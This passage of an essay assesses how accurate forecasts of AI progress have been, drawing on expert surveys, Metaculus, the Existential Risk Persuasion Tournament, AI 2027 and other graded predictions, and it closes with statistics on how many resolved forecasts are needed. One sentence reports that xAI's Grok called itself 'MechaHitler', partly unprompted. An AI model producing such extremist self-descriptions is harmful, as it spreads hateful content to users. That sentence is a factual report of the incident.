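Grading also required judgment. Levermore changed two grades after a reader objected, which worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.21, and he thought the true number of milestones met could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He decided that ChatGPT couldn't yet write a good high-school history essay. The judges in Scott Alexander's Asterisk magazine essay *Through a Glass Darkly* decided that it could, which made the 2016 forecast of 2023 for that milestone exactly right.

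Alexander found the 2016 answers astonishingly accurate until he looked at a repeat survey conducted in the summer of 2022. Its respondents expected AI to master poker by 2027, although a program had already beaten champions in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and met five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents had expected and none arrived later. That comparison is unfair because he was writing in 2023 and their earliest date was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. The 2012 database has the reverse problem. The respondents' stated uncertainty is a better test. If they had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones would ever have arrived before the date by which they gave them a 10% chance of arriving, but eight did so within a year.

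Alexander suspects that researchers tend to pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical expected date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years to go. A researcher who said "six or seven years" in 2016 would look prescient if the milestone arrived in 2023, but the same answer in 2022 would be badly wrong.

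The 2016 survey's forecast for competition mathematics now looks much too late. The researchers surveyed thought AI would take 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. Nine years after the survey, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a comparable contest for school students.

In early 2023, AI was still behind the 2016 forecasts for folding laundry and for computer games such as StarCraft and Angry Birds, although Levermore thinks no leading laboratory had seriously tried Angry Birds. A government that used the survey to decide which workers to retrain first would have chosen shop assistants who fold clothes over programmers.

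### How much the wording matters

Researchers' dates for human-level AI depend heavily on how the question is framed. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and asked most of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of those asked named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years away, or about 2040. The other half estimated the chance for fixed years, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away, or about 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and reported 2047.

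They asked another group when machines would be better and cheaper in every occupation, and the answer was 2116. This was later than the date given for machines mastering every task, which is a contradiction because occupations are made up of tasks. The 2016 survey had produced the same contradiction, with 45 years for all tasks and 122 years for all occupations. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

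A pension ministry could therefore find support for 2040, 2057 or 2116 in a single survey. Changes between surveys that use the same wording are more informative. The date for all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then another 13 years earlier by 2023. That is good evidence that recent progress had surprised researchers, but the 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year difference between the two ways of asking the question in 2023.

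### Metaculus against simple baselines

Few of the researchers in these surveys forecast regularly or receive a score for it. Users of Metaculus do both. The platform's staff analysed all of its resolved questions about AI, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with numerical ones:

| | Users' median forecast | Forecast weighted by past accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
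| Numerical questions (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numerical forecasts. It treats a question such as "How large will the largest model be?" as a long series of yes-or-no questions, one for each possible size, and averages their Brier scores. Lower scores are again better. The median forecasts had a skill of 0.17 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.44 on the numerical ones.

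Metaculus published the analysis to rebut a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance. It succeeded, but the baselines were easy to beat. The baseline for yes-or-no questions assigns 50% to every event. If only 30% of the events had happened, a forecaster who always said 30% would have scored 0.21, about the same as the users' median. For numerical questions, the baseline treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely, which nobody who knew the current value would do. A baseline that assumed the existing trend would continue would have been harder to beat.

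The 64 questions cover company strategy, export bans and new laws as well as what AI can do. Someone might be good at predicting whether a bill will pass but know little about how fast AI is improving. Metaculus acknowledges that a good record across these subjects does not guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 Metaculus questions that compared the forecasts with a simple formula based on past frequencies. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points overall, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. (He describes the second gain as about half the first, but it is 70%.) The AI questions may have been harder, or the formula may have done unusually well on them.

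Metaculus's long-range forecasts were much less steady. Its predicted date for a modest form of general AI, able to pass a university entrance exam and play video games, started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, rose by about 15 years, then fell sharply again in April 2022. Several users attributed the last drop to a Google paper that largely confirmed existing trends. An official who had followed the forecast would have changed plans three times in about two years.

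### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most informative test from this period is the tournament whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general. They forecast and debated in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They submitted their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

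By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what happened on four AI benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
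| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI on all four benchmarks, and the superforecasters did so by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how independent the four results are. If they were fully independent, multiplying the probabilities would give the full set of outcomes a chance of about 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters', a ratio of 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so someone who misjudged those improvements would have been wrong on all four. If the four results count as one, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1, which is weak evidence that the experts understand AI better.

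The experts' better results on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

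### Simple rules and combined forecasts

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that forecast no change and one that continued the current trend.

These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule scores almost perfectly when no disaster occurs, but it can never predict one. It must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose further than even the experts expected. The result for all 38 questions is therefore a good reason to doubt an individual's forecast, but it is weak evidence that AI will not improve.

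The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. The evidence that the median beat the no-change rule was weak, and there was no evidence that it beat the trend.

Other crowds have forecast more accurately than trend projections. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* that forecasters on its platform had an average error of 0.34 on 16 measures, compared with 0.56 for projections from past data. The crowd was more accurate on only half of the measures, so its lower average error probably came mostly from avoiding a few large errors. Sixteen measures is a small sample, but a crowd that notices when a trend is about to break would be especially useful to a government.

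### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's designers also hoped to learn whose estimates of extinction risk to believe. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the risks by 2100; if they had agreed, an official could have given their view more weight. Accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with estimates of each long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

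The results make a strong relationship between short-run accuracy and long-run judgment unlikely, but they do not rule out a modest one. With at most 169 participants, chance alone can produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. Scores based on 38 questions also depend heavily on luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker. If half of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2.

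Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, so they were a poor test of who understood it best. Participants also agreed more about near-term AI than about the risks of AI, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The AI 2027 team and their critics had the same problem at their 2025 workshop.

The AI experts' somewhat better forecasts of progress are not enough to show that their higher estimate of extinction risk was also right. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, so the benchmark results should probably raise the lower estimate a little. But the benchmarks measure only how well AI answers questions, and the gap between the two estimates also depends on whether people would lose control of such systems and what would happen if they did.

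The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, who gave that outcome a 99% chance against the experts' 91%.

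## Forecasts of AI progress graded in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 tournament's next large set of questions will not resolve until 2030, but several groups have since made forecasts with deadlines about a year away, and many of those deadlines have passed. The results cover company revenue, dangerous capabilities and public opinion as well as benchmarks, so they give a first idea of which aspects of AI people can forecast. In most cases the forecasters or their close colleagues graded the forecasts.

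### The AI Digest survey

The online publication AI Digest asked 421 people in its 2025 survey to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and they were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

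These are their median forecasts for five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Skill over "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
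| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |

The last column compares the forecasters' error with the error from assuming that scores would not change. By that measure they did worst on SWE-bench Verified, where they missed by only seven points but the score rose by only nine. On Cybench they missed by 20 points but predicted more than half of the rise. Scores were already climbing, so "no change" is an easy baseline to beat, and the skill figures somewhat overstate how well the forecasters did.

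Some respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of looking dangerous, so their forecasts reflected what companies would disclose as well as what models could do. Two of the results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench figure comes from a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

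The survey used OpenAI's own risk ratings to measure dangerous capabilities. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for models acting autonomously, and 30% that it would raise its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three ratings from one company are too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025.

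Many respondents doubted that models would invent truly new weapons, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also earn the high rating by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, and respondents underestimated that possibility. A biosecurity agency that relied on their 30% forecast would have planned for the wrong case.

The survey respondents' largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

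By contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from 0.4%.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than other respondents did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The survey therefore gives officials little reason to prefer either group's view of the 2030s.

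### The pace of AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, contains enough numerical predictions with dates for its authors to grade it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the result as a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 0.5 means that real progress is half as fast as the scenario predicted.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so progress was 2/6, or about 0.33, of the predicted pace. For benchmarks, the pace can be calculated from gains in score instead of time. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, or a pace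 of 0.19.

In February 2026 the project put the overall pace of AI progress at about 65% of the scenario's. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would fall between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

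The 65% depends heavily on the averaging method. The project averaged within categories such as revenue and benchmarks, then across them, which gave 58–66%. It did this to keep one topic from dominating, since seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project's reason is sensible, and its choice was hardly self-serving because it made the scenario look less accurate, but the 84% figure is just as easy to defend.

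One of the 15 also has two possible grades because the project incorrectly drew a curve in the scenario's supporting material. The curve showed how long a programming task AI would be able to complete. AI was progressing at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against the curve the project meant to draw, and at 0.66 times when measured against the one it published.

Another grade is low mainly because the forecasters revised an earlier estimate. AI 2027 gave figures for how much AI was speeding up software research at AI companies. The forecasters later decided that their figure for early 2025 had been too high, and their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as the scenario's starting value, so almost no progress appeared to have occurred. The true value is hard to establish in any case. In a controlled trial by METR, early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down,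 while Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median doubling of their coding speed.

In August 2026 the project regraded the scenario and put the pace at 70–90%. The two grades do not measure the same thing, though AI may well have sped up. For the second grade, the project dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its computing predictions for late 2025, citing their age. The benchmark predictions included the SWE-bench forecast, one of the worst misses, so removing it raised the average. Most of the computing predictions had been on schedule, so removing them probably lowered it. The project also began to estimate how much AI sped up research separately for public models and companies' internal ones, instead of using one number for both.

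The difference matters because the project uses the grade to adjust its forecasts. Programming becomes fully automated in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

The scenario's descriptions are harder to grade than its numbers. The project judged most of them to be on schedule, including agents that impressed people in demonstrations but proved unreliable at work. It admitted that some were easy, such as the prediction that companies would train models on a written specification of their behaviour, which companies already did. It was unclear whether one prediction had held. AI 2027 had said there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users deliberately prompted them, but xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to what users had typed and partly unprompted.

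An independent tracker divides the AI 2027 scenario into 53 predictions. By spring 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as still emerging or untestable. AI 2027 therefore succeeded on 51% of all its predictions, or 87% if the undecided ones are excluded. According to the tracker, dangers had also tended to arrive before the general abilities that were expected to produce them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws in 2026, about a year before the scenario's AI was due to do so.

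### Yes-or-no predictions and their graders

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has the longest continuous record of this kind. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, the report graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

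This 48% rate doesn't measure skill, because the predictions have no probabilities or baseline. The forecasters argue that a coin toss is the wrong comparison, since most of their predictions concern unlikely events, such as a particular merger collapsing. A 48% rate would be excellent if the typical event had a 20% chance of happening, but poor if it had a 60% chance.

The paper warns that partial hits leave room for generous grading. Eight of the first 59 predictions were graded as partial hits, as were five of the ten made in 2025. The success rate for the 2025 predictions could therefore be from 20% to 70%, depending on how strictly one reads their wording.

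Up to the 2024 edition, the authors scored 75% on predictions about what companies would build and sell, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment, with half credit included. The geopolitics and investment scores are based on only four predictions each, so one more success would have raised either by 25 points. Many of the misses were right about the direction but wrong about the date. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an open part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They counted this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The prediction would have helped a government decide whether to worry about chip supply, but not when to stockpile.

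In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, chose two tasks in each of five areas, one she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and one she gave a 20% chance. She checked these predictions on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | 80% task | 20% task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2* as well as a practised top player: no |
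| Logistics | Children's party: unclear | Wedding for 100 guests: no |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Festival-quality short film: no |
| Designing games | Simple visual novel: probably done | Excellent ten-hour text adventure: no |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply that AI should manage five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. About 60% of the forecast period had passed, so an even pace would have produced three. AI had managed three, which is on schedule, or four if the mathematics paper counts, which is a third ahead. Her conclusion therefore depends largely on the paper, a task she calls ambiguous. AI agents had proved more than a dozen open results, but people told her that the agents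 could not explain their work well enough to write the paper.

Cotra did much of the scoring with two AI models, Fable and Sol, which gave different answers on whether an AI had organised a children's party. Fable's answer was that one probably had, without anyone reporting it. Sol's answer was no, and Cotra leaned towards that. Fable had also completed one of the Pokémon games used for the first grade, so it was helping to score its own performance. Cotra points out that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

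Outsiders have graded *Situational Awareness*, the widely read 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In an audit after one year, Nathan Delisle found that computing power and algorithms were improving at roughly the pace Aschenbrenner had projected. A scorecard after two years listed three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as undecided.

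Aschenbrenner's wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall far behind those of the leading companies. In mid-2026, Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. One reader objected that these models were still well short of the frontier and that investors clearly believed in the leading companies' advantage. The reader and the grader agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what Aschenbrenner had predicted. The grader had used the broader reading because the essay's advice that governments guard AI models like state secrets depended on it. Outside graders remove one conflict of interest, but they still have to decide what a loosely worded prediction meant.

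### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started a more systematic record in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Participants give reasons for their forecasts, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

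Narayanan co-wrote the paper, which fits his view that forecasts of measurable milestones can earn trust. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would use 7% of American electricity, up from about 1%, and assist with 18% of working hours, up from about 4%.

The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The paper mistakenly reported this expected share of votes as a 23% chance of the scenario occurring, and that result was widely quoted.

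Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 30% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the vote for "rapid" is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10 = 34%. A colleague who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a third of the panel to call it rapid, would give nearly the same answer. At least one superforecaster later admitted to answering the simpler question of how probable each outcome was, so even the corrected figure probably mixes probabilities with predicted vote shares.

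After readers pointed this out, the institute changed the wording of the result. Its researchers defended the question, arguing that a vote in 2030 can be scored, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Critics also complained that the slow scenario already included AI able to do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, so anyone who expected less than that also had to choose "slow".

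Most of the panel's questions have deadlines in 2027, 2030 or 2040, so few have answers yet. One early result concerns METR's measure of how long a programming task AI can complete with an 80% success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the figure was 1.5 hours when a survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours, which was most of the increase that experts had expected for the rest of the year.

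### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025 the panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and mathematicians had solved only one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median probabilities were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more.

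AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem within about a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives an internal AI system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked every step.

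Murphy and colleagues' summary gave the experts' 60% forecast for 2040, which now looks respectable, with a Brier score of 0.16. The same experts' 10% forecast for 2027 scores much worse, at 0.81. An official who read only the summary would have learned that a solution was more likely than not by 2040, but not that it might be a year away.

People solved one problem in the 25 years after the institute announced the prize. If solutions kept arriving at random at that rate, the chance of another would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were almost the same, so for those years they added nothing to a baseline that ignores AI.

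Some of the sceptics among them had argued from this history. Others quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from producing anything serious on the problems. The optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of them, within a year or a year and a half. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, although a rival solved it.

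OpenAI set its model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September 2026, and says it solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026)). On Metaculus, 17 people had been forecasting when an AI would independently solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median was December 2035 (Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024)).

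If one event happens after people gave it a 10% chance, that doesn't prove they are badly calibrated. The panel's score may also depend on whether its organisers require the Clay Institute to have awarded a prize. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it does so, which is why several experts gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030. If the organisers require an award, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" despite both proofs, and the 10% forecast will score 0.01 instead of 0.81.

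### Which way the errors ran

The exercises erred in different directions on different subjects:

| Subject | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI Digest on Cybench and OSWorld | AI Digest on RE-Bench and FrontierMath | AI Digest and AI 2027 on SWE-bench |
| Mathematical research | The expert panel; Cotra | | |
| Company revenue | AI Digest, by about half | AI 2027 ($18 billion for OpenAI; actual about $20 billion) | *Situational Awareness* (a rate of about $100 billion; at most $60 billion by March 2026) |
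| Risk ratings | AI Digest on chemical and biological risk | AI Digest on cybersecurity and autonomy | |
| Public concern | | | AI Digest; AI 2027 |
| Speed-up of AI research | | | AI 2027 |

These errors are harder to correct than those of a weather forecaster who is always overconfident by the same amount. Raising every AI forecast because experts had underestimated progress in mathematics would have made the forecasts of public concern, which were already too high, less accurate. The revenue forecasts erred in different directions depending on the forecaster, because Aschenbrenner had expected much more than the others.

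Forecasters have so far done best on benchmarks, where they had frequent measurements and a clear recent trend. Epoch AI suggests that they did worse on AI's effects in the wider world partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. The AI Digest's respondents probably expected faster progress than almost anyone, but their revenue forecast was barely half of what customers paid. This is evidence against part of a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. The revenue result counts against the claim about usefulness.

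Benchmark scores are the easiest results to forecast but among the least useful to governments, which care more about whether a model helps an amateur make a weapon or how voters will react. AI Digest's respondents forecast both incorrectly.

### Grading one's own forecasts

These forecasters graded themselves, and some of their grades were unflattering. The AI Futures Project reported the lower of its possible averages in February, and the State of AI Report still counts its chip prediction as a miss. A bigger problem is that forecasters choose their own questions. Cotra could have picked ten other tasks, and the State of AI Report could fill its list with safe predictions or wild ones, so comparing their success rates doesn't show which forecaster knows more about AI.

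The measures also changed after the forecasts were made. OpenAI deleted a risk category, and METR revised its set of programming tasks. AI 2027's worst miss was on how many people would name AI as an important problem, and the forecasters later wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, since AI seemed to them a much bigger topic than a year earlier. But people who have just missed on one measure will tend to prefer another, and those who work on AI hear more about it than most people do.

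Most of these results also come from the same two years and the same few companies' models, so they are not independent.

Seismologists count a changed model as a new entry. Under that rule, AI 2027's mistaken curve would keep its grade of 0.66, and the corrected curve would get credit only for what happened after its publication.

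## How many results are enough, and how far they carry

AI forecasters have a few hundred resolved forecasts among them, counting Metaculus's 152 questions, the 38 from the 2022 tournament and those graded since. For a simple case, we can calculate how many would be enough, and the number is larger than most people would guess.

### A forecaster who says 70%

Suppose every question in a test concerns an event with a true chance of 70%. The forecaster knows this and always says 70%, while the baseline says 50%. The baseline's Brier score is 0.25 on every question. The forecaster scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, so she gains 0.16 on the baseline in the first case and loses 0.24 in the second. Her average gain is

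0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04

The standard deviation of the gain is 0.18, more than four times the average, so the result of a short test depends mostly on luck. The forecaster finishes ahead only if more than 60% of the events happen, which on a ten-question test means at least seven. The chance of that is 65%, so about one time in three, a forecaster who knows the exact odds fails to beat someone who answers 50% to everything.

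Researchers often want a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage (its power), and only a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. For a large number of independent questions, the normal distribution gives

Questions needed = (2.8 × standard deviation / average gain)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. This forecaster would need about 165 questions. A test using Metaculus's 64 yes-or-no questions about AI would detect the forecaster's skill only about 42% of the time, and one using the tournament's 38 questions about 27% of the time.

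The number needed depends heavily on how good the baseline is:

| True chance, correctly forecast | Baseline | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 18 |
| 70% | 50% | 165 |
| 70% | 60% | 660 |
| 70% | 65% | 2,640 |

Halving the gap in accuracy between forecaster and baseline quadruples the number of results needed to detect it. A young field can therefore show quite soon that its forecasts beat coin tosses, but it will need far longer to show that they beat a sensible extrapolation of the trend, which is the comparison an official should care about.

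### Why AI questions count for less

All these figures assume that each result is fresh information. When results share causes, a better guide is the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would carry as much information. If the score gains on any two questions have a correlation of r, then

Effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of r = 0.1, 64 questions are equivalent to 8.8 independent ones, 165 to 9.5, and 10,000 to 9.99. Adding questions brings the effective sample size closer to 1/r, which is ten here, but never above it. Even an unlimited supply of questions could match 165 independent results only if the correlation were below 0.006.

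A correlation of 0.1 sounds mild, and it takes only a moderate swing in the pace of AI progress to produce it. Suppose fast and slow years are equally likely, and that 85% of the events in the test happen in a fast year and 55% in a slow one. The forecaster's 70% is still right on average. The correlation between any two outcomes is the square of the 15-point swing, divided by the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome:

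0.15² / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.107

In a slow year, only 55% of events tend to happen, and the forecaster needs 60%. She will probably lose to the coin toss on 100 questions and almost certainly on a million, so asking more questions about the same year doesn't help her. Forecasting more years would help, but each year adds at most about nine effective results. She would need about 18 years, and the pace in each would have to be unrelated to the pace in the others.

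AI questions have this problem because a few companies, using similar methods, produce most of the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures of progress and found that three sped up around when reasoning models appeared. Over the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and let models do more computing before answering. A forecaster who did not foresee those changes would have been wrong on three measures for one reason. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on work under such tight limits.

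Two measures can also move together because of how people build them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the organisation's combined index of benchmark results accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and METR's measure of task length by 40% that October, and Epoch AI describes the two findings as consistent. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objects that they may share a measurement artefact, since the models influence which benchmarks exist. If so, the second acceleration adds little support to the first.

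Mixing in questions about elections, chip exports or company revenue would lower the correlation. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, for example, guessed too low on revenue and too high on public concern. But the total score would then show less about any one subject, as it did with Metaculus's mixed set of AI questions.

### Can anyone detect an exaggerated rare risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that testing forecasts of very unlikely events would take an impractically large number of results. In their 2024 essay for *AI as Normal Technology*, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability, and G does too unless it is below 1%, when G reports 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance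 of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

Their reasoning is that the forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly on those. With a floor of ε, here 0.01, the average difference over all events is about ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score. Each forecaster's score varies much more than that by luck. The number of forecasts needed rises with the inverse square of the difference, so it is roughly 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

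However, this setup is unusual in having F and G forecast different events. Most of the variation that hides F's advantage arises because one forecaster happens to draw harder questions than the other. Forecasting tournaments avoid this by giving everyone the same questions. F and G would then have identical scores on 99% of the events, and those scores would cancel out in the comparison.

Redoing the calculation shows how much this matters. For a 95% chance that F is ahead,

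Forecasts needed = 1.645² × variance of the difference / (average advantage)²

With the logarithmic score, F's average advantage works out at ε²/4, or 0.000025 per event, in both setups. The variance of the difference is about 0.5 when the events are different and about 0.000025 when they are the same, roughly 20,000 times smaller. The results are:

| Comparison | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
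|---|---|---|
| Different events, Narayanan and Kapoor's rough estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, full calculation | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same events, all with true chances below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

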